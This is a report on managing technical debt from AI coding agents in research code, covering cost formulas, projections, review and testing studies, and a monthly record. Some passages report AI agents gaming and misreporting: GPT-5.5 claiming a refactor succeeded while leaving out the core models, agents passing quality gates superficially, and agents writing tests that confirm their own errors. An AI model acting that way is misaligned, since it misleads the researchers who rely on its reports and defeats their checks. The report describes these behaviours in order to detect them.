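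Experiments can also depend on code that never enters the main codebase. Suppose a researcher combines one colleague's unfinished branch (a separate line of changes to the code) with another colleague's new scoring function. The experiment works, and someone else copies the combination. A count of merged lines would miss this code, but an error in the scoring function would affect the results of its author and both people who reused it.

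### Figures that would separate new work from repair

Suppose two teams each merge 80,000 lines of code and run 40 experiments in October. The first team used 8,000 of its lines to repair or replace code that agents had written since June, and the second used 50,000. Their activity counts are identical, but the first team has 72,000 lines of new work and the second has 30,000.

OpenAI's November report measures output by lines of code changed, research experiments and an index called the OpenAI ECI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how the company allocates computing power. These are the laboratories' main public measures, and none of them covers the churn of agent-written research code, the share of its defects that survive, or the time that maintenance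 takes as the code ages.

The laboratories could probably calculate all three from records they already have. For maintenance time, they could record the human hours and agent spending on a recurring task, such as adding a dataset, and group the results by the age and authorship of the surrounding code. They would need to compare modules of similar difficulty, since people may give agents the easier ones. Publishing these averages would probably reveal much less to competitors than the details Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

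OpenAI keeps a public record of corrections to its mathematics. It released a set of results from an internal model on October 6 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others that day and made more fixes later in the month, according to The Rundown AI, which cites the project's revision history. Outsiders can use this record to count how many manuscripts needed rework and how soon, but they can't do this for OpenAI's research code.

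## Calculating whether later costs cancel an early speedup

A research group that keeps its own records can estimate whether an agent has saved it time overall. It sets the hours saved at first against two later costs, slower changes and silent errors:

net saving = S − (n × h × f) − (p × C)

S is the number of hours the agent saves at first. The group later makes n changes to the code. Each change would take h hours if a person had written the code, and takes a fraction f longer because an agent wrote it. The last term is the chance of a silent error, p, multiplied by the hours lost if one occurs, C.

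Both f and p are differences between the agent's code and the code a person would have written. If a colleague's script would have had a 1% chance of a silent error and the agent's has a 3% chance, p is 2%. If the agent's code is easier to change or safer than a colleague's, the corresponding term becomes a further saving.

Only changes that run into the agent's flaws count towards n. *Quantifying Technical Debt* uses the term "interest probability" for the chance that a change does so. The group also has to decide how far ahead to count. *Identification and Measurement of Technical Debt Requirements in Software Development* (2021), a literature review, describes adding up the interest up to a chosen date. An early date gives a cautious estimate.

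All the inputs in the following examples are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for research code.

### A script and a shared library

Suppose an agent writes a one-off script and a shared library. Ignoring silent errors, the saving S for either one disappears when the extra work, f, reaches S / (n × h).

| | Script | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved at first | 5 | 20 |
| Later changes | 2 | 100 |
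| Hours per change | 2 | 3 |
| Total hours of later changes | 4 | 300 |
| Extra cost that cancels the saving | 125% | 6.7% |

Changes to the script would have to take more than twice as long to cancel the time the agent saved. For the library, 12 extra minutes on each three-hour change would be enough. If the agent's code makes every change 10% slower, the group still saves 4.6 hours overall on the script but loses 10 on the library, even though the agent initially saved four times as many hours on the library.

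The library's threshold depends heavily on how many changes run into the flaws. If only 40 of the 100 do, it rises to 16.7%.

Measurements of how long later changes take are too uncertain to show whether a real library would fall above or below 6.7%. In Borg and colleagues' trial, the interval ran from 45% less time to 32% more. For this library, that range is equivalent to between 155 hours saved and 76 hours lost.

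Technical debt may also add to the agents' own work. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 pull requests written by agents, found that agents reviewing unhealthy code took more turns and used more context without making more comments. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is only weak evidence that unhealthy code takes more work to review.

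### Adding a wasted training run

The loss from a silent error can far exceed either saving. Suppose the script prepares data for a training run that costs $20,000 in computing, and the group values a researcher's hour at $100. If an error ruins the run, the group loses computing worth 200 hours, plus perhaps 30 hours to trace the fault and repeat the work, so C is 230 hours.

With changes 10% slower, the script still saved 4.6 hours. An extra error risk of 4.6 / 230, or 2%, cancels that. The script looked very safe when maintenance was the only later work counted, but two more ruined runs per hundred such scripts would cancel the group's entire saving.

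The losses are also uneven, which the average doesn't show. Most groups would save a few hours on each script and never see the error, while an unlucky one would lose more than a month of work. A group that can afford only one large run should therefore worry about the bad case more than the average suggests. By the same calculation, a one-hour check that cuts the extra risk from 2% to 1% saves 2.3 hours on average. That makes it worth doing here, but not for a script whose output feeds a $200 run.

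Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, reached a similar result for commercial software. He simulated teams of developers and agents over two years in 432 scenarios and searched for the cheapest team in each. Bugs that reached users were the largest cost. The cheapest team cost 4.8 times as much under the most severe assumptions about debt as under the mildest, mainly because agents in the model introduce more bugs and reviewers catch fewer as debt builds up.

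The cheapest teams often spent nothing on refactoring, design or documentation agents when bugs were cheap, but that spending paid for itself when bugs were expensive. The 4.8 figure depends on Herbold's assumed prices, which run from $100 for a minor bug to $120 million for a security bug in a safety-critical system. None of those prices covers a wasted training run, but the same reasoning applies to research code, where the price of an error can matter more to the decision than the hours of maintenance.

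### Projecting a whole team

Suppose a team produces one unit of work a month. After it adopts agents, its output rises to 1.5, close to the 46% gain from AI at the company in the pull-request study. Debt then lowers output by 3% each month, and the team does nothing about it. Its output in month t is 1.5 × 0.97^(t − 1).

1. Output falls below the old rate when the 0.97 term drops below 1/1.5, or 0.667. That takes ln 1.5 / −ln 0.97 = 13.3 months.
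2. Total output after t months is 1.5 × (1 − 0.97^t) / 0.03, which simplifies to 50 × (1 − 0.97^t).
3. Without agents, the total would have been t. After 29 months the team with agents is still slightly ahead, at 29.3. After 30 months it has produced 29.95, so the lead is gone.

Now suppose the team spends a tenth of its effort on repairs from the start, and this keeps the debt constant. Its output is 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 every month.

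| Month | Output that month, no repairs | Total, no repairs | Total, with repairs | Total, no agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.21 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| 14 | 1.01 | 17.4 | 18.9 | 14 |
| 24 | 0.74 | 25.9 | 32.4 | 24 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 29.95 | 40.5 | 30 |

The team that repairs its code is behind at first and catches up after about eight months. If the project ends in month six, skipping repairs is the better choice, because the team produces the equivalent of 8.35 months of its old output, compared with 8.1 with repairs. If the project runs for two years, the team that makes repairs is ahead by about six and a half months of old output.

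The team that makes no repairs drops below its old rate in month 15. It is still more than three months of work ahead at that point, and it takes about another 15 months to lose that lead.

### Varying the 3%

No study has measured a steady monthly loss like this one, so the result should be tested against other rates.

| Monthly loss to debt | Output falls below the old rate after | Lead is gone after | Repairs pull ahead after |
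|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 months | 88 months | 22 months |
| 2% | 20 months | 44 months | 12 months |
| 3% | 13 months | 30 months | 8 months |
| 5% | 8 months | 18 months | 5 months |

At 1% a month, the slowdown comes too late to matter to most research projects, but at 5% it comes within the term of an ordinary grant. The last column assumes that repairs take a tenth of the team's effort at every rate, although a team that loses only 1% a month would probably need less.

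The loss should also exclude any slowdown that debt would have caused even without agents. If the team's old codebase was already slowing the work by 1% a month, the team with agents should be compared with that falling rate, and it stays ahead for about 20 months instead of 13.

A constant percentage is probably too pessimistic over long periods, because it implies that debt can eventually stop nearly all work. Debt would take about 60% of the team's output after 30 months. Herbold instead caps the agents' slowdown from debt at 6%, 23% or 40%, depending on the scenario. He based these caps on a survey in which developers spent an average of 23% of their time dealing with debt.

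With the same 3% monthly loss, those limits give very different results:

- If the loss stops at 6%, output settles at 1.41.
- If it stops at 23%, output settles at about 1.16, and the team never falls below its old rate.
- If it stops at 40%, output settles at 0.9, and the early lead lasts about 49 months.

Technical debt cancels a 1.5-fold speedup if it eventually reduces output by a third, since 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. He et al.'s estimates for the Cursor projects implied that debt would reduce the next month's new lines of code by 6% to 22%. That is less than a third, but debt could keep accumulating for longer than they measured.

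Colla (2026), in *A Preliminary Model for Managing Technical Debt in an Agile Environment*, offers a curve with no fixed limit:

speed = base speed / (1 + γ × debt)

Here γ is how strongly each unit of debt slows the team. A slower team writes less code and adds less debt, so its speed falls more gradually. On this curve, a team that loses 3% of its speed in the first month and repairs none of the debt falls below its old rate after about 20 months and uses up its lead after about 50.

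Colla's model also shows when a tenth of the team's effort is enough for repairs. Suppose each hour of new work leaves α hours of debt, and a fraction β of repair effort is wasted or creates new faults. If the team spends a share u of its effort on repairs, debt stays level when α × (1 − u) = (1 − β) × u, which gives

u = α / (α + 1 − β)

If ten hours of new work leave one hour of debt and a tenth of repair effort is wasted, u, the share of time spent on repairs, is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. If they leave four and a half hours of debt instead, u rises to a third. Output with a 1.5× speedup is then 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, so the team is no faster than it was before it had agents. A group can estimate α, the hours of debt left by each hour of new work, by recording how much of each month's work goes to fixing code from earlier months, although this misses any flaws it hasn't found yet.

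### The case for postponing repairs

All of these calculations assume that later work will cost what it does today. Several developers think this is a mistake, because better models will make the same work cheaper. Shapiro (2026) points out in *This is a Time of Technical Deflation* that technical debt is owed in work, and the price of work is falling. Duffield (2026) goes further in *Negative-interest tech debt*, arguing that the interest rate on this debt may now be negative. A bad modelling decision could be easier to fix in six months than it is today, even if a lot of new code depends on it by then.

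If a better model halves the time each change to the library takes, the 300 hours of later changes shrink to 150. Those changes would then have to take 13.3% longer, rather than 6.7%, to cancel the early saving. This assumes the model is available for all 100 changes. If 40 of them happen before its release, later changes take 210 hours and the threshold is 9.5%.

Some evidence suggests that clean-up is getting faster. *Benchmarking Coding Agents on New vs Legacy Codebases* (Linkov, 2026) describes how Wisedocs, a company that processes medical claims, spent six months merging about ten old code repositories into one. OpenAI's o3 model needed three hours of back-and-forth for one well-defined part of the job and made ten major mistakes. When Linkov repeated the task, Sonnet 4.6 needed one correction and Opus 4.8 more or less solved it on the first attempt. He estimates that the task would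 now take a fifth of the time.

He then asked GPT-5.5 to do the whole refactor. It reported success after about ten minutes, but had written only 2,000 lines of scaffolding and left out the machine learning models the system was meant to run. Newer LLMs would probably get further, but the fivefold gain came from a task with clear limits and shouldn't be assumed for a whole codebase.

Graham writes in *Stop worrying about technical debt* that whenever a new frontier model comes out, he has it go through his company's codebase and fix what older models missed, so he expects most debt to last only a few months. His argument is strongest for features that may turn out to be unwanted. He would rather release a rough version, learn from it, and have an agent rebuild the parts that proved useful.

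Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, put that argument into a formula. A quick version creates a repair bill, but the team pays it only if the idea works. Leaving out their discount for time, a quick version is worthwhile when

hours saved now > q × D + (1 − q) × R

where q is the chance that the idea works, D is the cost of cleaning up the quick version, and R is how much more of the careful version the team could reuse if the idea fails.

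Suppose a quick prototype of a new training method takes 20 hours and a careful one takes 50, so the quick one saves 30. The method has a 20% chance of working, in which case cleaning up the quick prototype would take 40 hours, so the expected cleanup time is 0.2 × 40 = 8 hours. If the method fails, the careful version's data loader and tests would save 20 hours on the next idea, which adds 0.8 × 20 = 16 hours to the expected cost of the quick version. The total is 24 hours, less than the 30 saved, so the quick version is better. If the reusable parts would save 30 hours instead, the total would be 32 and the careful version would be better, even though the method will probably fail. Research groups often move from a failed idea to a closely related one, so the savings from reusable parts may be large for them.

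The paper has no data and is mainly about start-ups. It also identifies a weakness in the case for postponing repairs. If agents make it less work to clean up code later, they also make it less work to write it carefully now, so a shortcut saves less. If an agent can add tests and remove duplication in half an hour, waiting a year for a better model could save at most half an hour.

### When waiting costs more than it saves

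Waiting for a better model to speed up a repair doesn't save time overall if the flaw wastes more time in the meantime than the faster repair saves. Suppose ten scripts each contain their own copy of a faulty loader. Fixing them now would take two hours per script, or 20 hours, and the fault wastes an hour a month. Waiting a year would waste 12 hours, so it would save time only if the better model cut the repair to less than eight hours.

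| In a year | Repair | Interest over the year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs take half the time, still 10 scripts | 10 hours | 12 hours | 22 hours |
| Repairs take a fifth of the time, still 10 scripts | 4 hours | 12 hours | 16 hours |
| Repairs take a fifth of the time, now 40 scripts | 16 hours | At least 12 hours | At least 28 hours |

Waiting saves time only in the second row. Even with Linkov's fivefold improvement, it no longer saves time once the number of scripts has doubled to 20, because 20 × 0.4 + 12 = 20. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari call a shortcut contagious if it takes more work to repair as other code comes to depend on it.

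Agents make this kind of growth easy. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), an experience report on AI-assisted development, describes a developer who proposed a single model for a program's scoring rules. The AI assistant advised against it as over-engineering, and the logic ended up copied in many places. This caused no visible trouble while the program supported only one way of grading, but afterwards each change had to be made in every copy. The report concludes that technical debt became easy to take on but did not become easy to service.

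If Anthropic's eightfold rise in code brings eight times as much new debt, each repair must take one-eighth as much work to keep the total work of clearing each quarter's debt the same.

*The Subprime Technical Debt Crisis*, by One Happy Fellow, describes how postponing repairs could go wrong. Each new model lets a team repair some of its debt but also add features faster, so the team keeps its codebase at the limit of what current models can handle. When progress slows, the team can no longer rely on a better model to repair the debt. Nobody has seen this happen, because models have kept improving. Duffield, who argues for postponing repairs, also calls it a gamble and says a company that times it wrong could become unable to release new features.

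Bad code may also make clean-up riskier. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) reports a CodeScene study in which six language models refactored 5,000 programs. The risk of defects was 30% higher in the less healthy code. Newer models may cope better, but the result suggests that an agent may not clean up a neglected codebase as safely as a tidy one. Fowler also notes that nobody knows what tokens will cost once AI companies stop subsidising them, so repairs could take fewer hours but cost more.

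### Lost reasons and finished results

Better models can restructure code even if nobody remembers how it works, but they can't read the reasons for a decision if nobody wrote them down. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* warns that AI could reduce technical debt while speeding up the loss of a team's shared understanding and of the recorded reasons for its decisions. A codebase might then score better on duplication and complexity while the team becomes less able to judge whether a change is safe.

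A future model could recover some of that understanding. For example, it could remove the 2,000-word document limit, run the job and see whether the graphics card runs out of memory. But if the researcher had left out long documents because they were badly scanned, the job would run fine without the limit and the training data would get worse. Writing down the reason at the time would have taken a minute, and recovering it later would take at least as much effort, however much models improve.

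Linkov concludes that Wisedocs was right not to wait. The refactor made the system faster and cheaper to run, and some features that used to take months to release now take less than a week. Waiting for better models would have delayed these benefits by another year. During the refactor, people reviewed every pull request, partly so that other developers would learn how the new code worked. However, this is one company's account of its own project, and some of the later speed came from better coding tools.

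Postponing a fix is hardest to justify when the error has already affected results. Suppose the document limit spoiled a dozen experiments that each used $5,000 of computing. Repeating them costs $60,000, or 600 researcher-hours at the earlier rate. If correcting the code takes eight hours today and one minute next year, waiting saves almost eight hours out of 608, but running one more experiment with the fault adds another 50. A better model could still reduce the cost by finding that the limit affected only three of the experiments, but the group would first have to know that something was wrong to ask it to check.

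Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari use the term "epistemic debt" for shortcuts that make an experiment's result less reliable. Tidying the code later can't remove this debt, because the experiment was meant to inform a decision that the group may already have made. A better model could take seconds to repair the evaluation script that skipped the contracts, but the group would still have spent months building on the worse classifier.

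Graham makes an exception for architecture, because early structural choices are harder to undo. For research code, the exception should also cover data preparation and scoring. Cleaning up a long function in a plotting script can wait for the next model.

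## Limiting debt through tests, review, refactoring and deletion

A research group can't check and tidy everything its agents write, so it has to decide which code deserves the effort. These six steps are in the order in which a new piece of code would reach them:

1. Decide how long the code should live.
2. Set its standard accordingly.
3. Write the acceptance test before the agent starts.
4. Keep each change small enough to review.
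5. Delete experiments that have ended.
6. Refactor a script before it enters a shared library.

### Deciding how long the code should live

The researcher decides whether the agent is writing a one-off script, part of a shared library, or infrastructure. A note at the top of the file records this decision, the code's owner, and a date by which someone will delete or promote the code. The note takes about a minute to write. It is worth writing because a small slowdown in later changes can cancel the time the agent saves on a library, though not on a script. This argument rests on arithmetic rather than a trial.

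The decision has failed if a script is still running after its date or if another file imports it. A short program can check for both every week. The owner then has to remove the import or bring the script up to library standards.

### Setting the standard

| Expected life | What the code needs before anyone relies on it |
|---|---|
| Days or weeks (one-off script) | An invariant, plus a hand-checked case if the result will go into a paper |
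| Months or years (shared library) | All of the above, tests on bad input, written reasons for default settings, and a human reviewer |
| Longer than its authors stay (infrastructure) | All of the above, a comparison with known answers, and a rerun of a small past experiment after each change |

A group can try to enforce these standards through a file of standing instructions, often called AGENTS.md, which most agents read at the start of each session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects, with and without the developers' own instruction files. The developers' files raised the average success rate by 2.4%, which could easily be chance, and raised the cost by up to 19%. Compared with no file, files written by AI models slightly lowered the success rate and raised the cost by over 20%.

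But the agents did follow specific instructions. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never when it didn't. The models are about a year old, and Gloaguen and colleagues didn't measure maintainability. Still, the result supports writing a few rules that an agent couldn't guess, such as "stop if a file can't be read", rather than a long description of the codebase.

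General requests for good code seem less useful. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code, then reran ten methods on the same models. When models had a single attempt, adding an instruction about quality raised maintainability alerts per 1,000 lines for all four models in the main comparison. The prompts already stated a requirement, such as a naming rule, so this tested an extra reminder rather than instructions in general. Orlanski and colleagues found that prompts improved the code at first but couldn't stop it from deteriorating as agents extended it. Specific feedback may work slightly better. In *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026), feedback about recurring flaws reduced the targeted alerts by 11.1%.

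### Satisfying the checker

A group can also use a quality gate, an automatic rule that blocks a change until it meets some condition, such as having no static analysis alerts. Kadam tested something close to this, a loop that showed the model up to three alerts at a time. It kept a revision only if the alerts fell and the visible tests still passed. Another method generated four versions, discarded those that failed the visible tests, and kept the one with the fewest alerts. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.5:

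| | One attempt | Best of four | Alert loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability alerts per 1,000 lines | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 |
| Average cognitive complexity per function | 7.68 | 7.26 | 7.75 |
| AI judge's rating (1–5) | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| Success on DeepSWE, a test of changes to whole repositories | 75.2% | 71.9% | 66.2% |

The loop removed nearly two-thirds of the alerts but hardly changed complexity. It also lowered the DeepSWE score by nine points, more than the margin of error, though the other three models in the main comparison showed no clear drop. Choosing the best of four removed fewer alerts but caused no clear loss of correctness, and the AI judge preferred the result. Two human raters saw no clear difference between the two methods, so the loop's code was probably not much worse to read, but it wasn't as good as the alert count would suggest.

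A fix can also remove an alert and leave the code worse. Suppose a gate rejects the `except Exception` line in the loop that skipped the contracts. The agent can replace it with `except UnicodeDecodeError`, which names the exact error the contracts cause. The alert disappears, but the script still leaves the contracts out of the score, and the next reader has less reason to be suspicious. An agent can similarly meet a complexity limit by splitting one long function into three that pass a dozen variables to each other. Kadam's review includes a case in which deleted code got a perfect maintainability score.

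Gates are most useful for faults that matter in their own right, such as undefined names and missing random seeds. They take little effort to run, but someone has to spend time on each false alarm. A gate is failing if alerts fall month after month but changing the code still takes just as long.

### Writing the acceptance test first

An acceptance test defines the result that would satisfy the person who asked for the code. If the agent writes this test after the code, it may simply confirm its own mistake. Suppose the agent tries its loader on ten files, two of them in the old encoding. Eight documents come back, so it writes:

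```python
assert len(load_all(ten_files)) == 8
```

The test passes now but will fail when somebody repairs the loader, and that person may conclude that the repair was wrong. The researcher, who knows that all ten files should load, would have written 10.

*AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that code and tests generated in the same model context can share wrong assumptions. A second agent with a fresh context may help, but only if it works from the researcher's request instead of the finished code. The test-first instructions in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) tell the agent to take expected results from the request, "never from what the code currently returns".

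The evidence on AI-written tests is mixed. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), AI-written test suites caught at most about 30% of faults, even when the models had a specification and inputs that triggered the faults. *REAgent* (2026) reports that 12.97% of tests from a simple prompt were correct, compared with 23% to 46% for a method that first worked out the requirements. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found that AI-written tests caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' human-written tests caught 17.2%. That comparison favours the AI, because the models wrote their tests during a bug fix, with relevant context, while the human tests were general. Agents may therefore be better at preventing known faults from returning than at finding unknown ones.

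Only telling an agent to write tests first can backfire. In *TDAD* (2026), this instruction raised the rate at which agents broke working features to 9.94%, higher than with no instruction. *TDAD* argues that agents need to know which existing tests their change could affect. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), test-first methods improved results on 20 web applications, but wrong test verdicts sometimes led the agent to repair code that already worked.

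Hand-checked cases can serve as the acceptance test if the researcher writes them before the agent starts and keeps two or three hidden from it. Writing them is quick unless the group hasn't decided what the right answer is, which it would need to do anyway. The clearest signs of failure are an agent that edits the acceptance test and code that passes the visible cases but not the hidden ones.

### Keeping changes small enough to review

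A change is a reasonable size if its purpose fits in one sentence and a colleague can read it closely in half an hour. Changes that affect results should be separate from changes that only tidy the code.

Small changes also help automated reviewers. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave AI reviewers 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments. In February, the best rate was 47.7%. The reviewers did worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of work, and bugs that required knowledge of distant parts of the codebase. Their performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a company's private repositories, which are probably a better guide to a research group's library than famous public projects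 are.

Most of these researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Other tests give a wide range of results:

- In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of 265 security flaws and Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0%.
- In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), even the strongest reviewer found only about a third of known defects.
- In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), which studied developers' responses to the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit, 35.8% of the issues it raised were false alarms.

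The tests used different bugs, models and scoring rules, so a group can't use any of these rates to predict how well a reviewer would do on its own code. The group can get a better estimate by collecting ten silent errors from its past, giving the reviewer the changes that introduced them, and counting how many the reviewer finds. It could do this in an afternoon and repeat it with each new model.

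None of these benchmarks directly measures whether a reviewer notices that correct code answers the wrong scientific question. The 2,000-word document limit would be hard to catch, because nothing in the change shows that a colleague will later need long contracts. Yang and colleagues also found that reviewers sometimes trusted misleading descriptions and comments. If the agent had described the limit as a way to save memory, an AI reviewer might well have accepted it.

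The author can make such errors easier to catch by stating in the review request what the code is meant to do, for example "the training data must include documents of every length". A limit on document length then contradicts a written requirement. A person still has to decide whether the requirement is right, because automated code review cannot settle that.

Automated review doesn't necessarily reduce the workload of human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. Of the developers asked, 71% said their own reviews had shifted towards design and intent, but those who used AI for review didn't find it easier to keep up with the number of changes. Developers rated it more helpful to move work back to the author, for instance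 by having the author go through an AI review before asking a colleague. These are opinions rather than measured savings, but the practice requires few resources and fits how a small group works.

Splitting up changes takes the author time and gives reviewers more requests to read. The practice has failed if reviewers approve large changes within minutes, or if the author can't explain a line without asking the agent.

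### Deleting experiments that have ended

When an experiment ends, its owner should either delete the code or give a reason to keep it. The evidence for deletion is indirect. Agents learn from the code they find in a codebase. In Pan and colleagues' study, for example, the agent reused its own faulty method in the next task. Removing old switches also makes testing easier. Cutting ten on/off switches to four leaves 16 combinations, few enough to test them all.

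A paper's results may depend on the old code, so the owner should first label the exact version that produced them and save its settings, software versions and random seeds. Reproducing one figure from that record is a good test of whether the record is complete. This could take an hour or two for a small experiment, and longer for one that used unusual hardware.

An agent can list functions that no other file calls, but the list will be unreliable for research code because notebooks, job scripts and configuration files often call functions by name. The owner should also check the logs to see when someone last ran the code. The group is deleting too early if people keep restoring deleted files, and too little if the number of switches rises every month.

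### Refactoring before code enters a shared library

When a second person wants to use a script, the group must choose between copying it and turning it into a library function. Refactoring the script then takes less work than doing so after a dozen experiments depend on it. An agent can do much of this work, but a study of refactoring by agents suggests that people should choose what to restructure.

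*Agentic Refactoring* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 15,000 commits by coding agents in open-source Java projects. The first version counted 15,451 refactoring operations and reported that agents tended to make small, local edits. The 2026 revision counts 51,412 operations and no longer finds most of the difference between agent and human refactoring.

| Type of refactoring | Agents, first version | Agents, revised version | People |
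|---|---|---|---|
| High-level: changes only names, parameters or other parts visible elsewhere | 43.0% | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Medium-level: changes those parts and the code inside | 21.2% | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Low-level: changes only the code inside a function | 35.8% | 27.6% | 24.4% |

"High-level" is misleading here because it includes renaming a function and adding a label to it, so a similar share of high-level changes doesn't show that agents redesign software as people do. In the revised version, the two most common operations were renaming a variable and changing its type.

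Removing duplication was the main purpose of 1.1% of agents' refactoring commits, compared with 13.7% of human refactoring. For reuse, the figures were 4.6% and 12.9%. About four-fifths of the agents' commits aimed at general maintainability or readability. The exact gaps are uncertain because a language model sorted the agents' commits, while the human figures come from an older study of Microsoft developers. The agents may also have ignored duplication because nobody asked them to remove it.

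Measured quality hardly improved: the median change in the number of code smells was zero, and a small group of commits accounted for most of the reduction. Medium-level changes did shorten the affected classes (Java's main unit of code) by a median of about 15 lines. Splitting off part of a class shortened it by a median of 87.5 lines, but the code moved into a new class, and Horikawa and colleagues didn't measure whether the whole project became simpler. The study therefore provides good evidence that agents tidied code, but little that they fixed structural problems. About 89% of the commits came from OpenAI's Codex, and newer agents may do better, especially with clear instructions.

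The researchers suggest that developers find the structural problems and leave the mechanical work to agents. In a research codebase, a person might list the five functions that load the same dataset, decide how each should handle a missing file, and then ask an agent to merge them. An agent told only to "clean up this module" is more likely to rename variables.

More than a third of the refactoring operations (36.6%) were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring. A reviewer of such a commit has to work out which edits were meant to change the program's behaviour. The group should therefore refactor in a separate change, run the old and new versions on the same data, and explain any difference in the output, even if the new output looks better. This might take from an hour to a few days. The refactoring has failed if people keep using their own copies of the script after the library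 version exists.

### Keeping a monthly record

Gəruslu and colleagues note that studies usually judge maintainability from static analysis instead of following maintenance over time. A research group can record its own maintenance in perhaps an hour a month. The time limits in this table are rules of thumb, and a small group will need at least three months of data to keep one unusual task from distorting the results.

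| What to record | Trend that should prompt action |
|---|---|
| Churn, separately for code under two weeks old, two weeks to three months old, and older | Repairs to code over three months old rise for three months in a row |
| Median working time for a recurring kind of change, in old and new modules | Old modules get slower relative to new ones for three months |
| Silent errors found after someone used the result, with the date of the mistake and the results affected | The same kind of error occurs twice, or errors go unnoticed for longer |
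| Share of working hours and agent spending that goes on clean-up | The share rises for three months but old modules don't get easier to change |

Churn in older code is worrying mainly when it comes from repairs, so the record should separate repairs from new features and deletions. If repairs are rising, the group should list the files behind the increase and fix the worst one or two. The group should also briefly check old code with very low churn, in case people are avoiding it.

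Better AI models can speed up work even as debt grows, so it helps to compare old modules with new ones. Suppose that in January, adding a dataset takes five hours in an old module and four in a new one. In July, it takes four and a half hours in the old module and two in the new one. Work in both has become faster, but the old module has gone from 25% slower than the new one to 125% slower. Before refactoring, the group should find out what takes the extra time, excluding time spent waiting for review. If both modules slow down by the same proportion, the cause is more likely to be harder tasks or something the modules share, such as a slow test system.

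The number of silent errors found is hard to interpret because a group that looks harder will find more, so a rise after the group adds new checks may be a good sign. The time each error went unnoticed and the number of results it affected are more useful measures. If an error recurs, the group should add an automatic check for it and search the codebase for copies. If an error reached a paper, the group should immediately review every result that used the same code. If the group records no errors for six months, someone can plant one in a test copy of the code to see whether the checks catch it.

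The share of effort a group should spend on clean-up depends on how quickly new debt appears. If the share is falling while old modules take longer to change, the group is probably putting off repairs it needs. If the share is rising and changes to those modules are still getting slower, more clean-up of the same kind is unlikely to help. The group should instead move the effort to the files where the repairs and silent errors occur, and give agents less new work in those files until they are faster to change.
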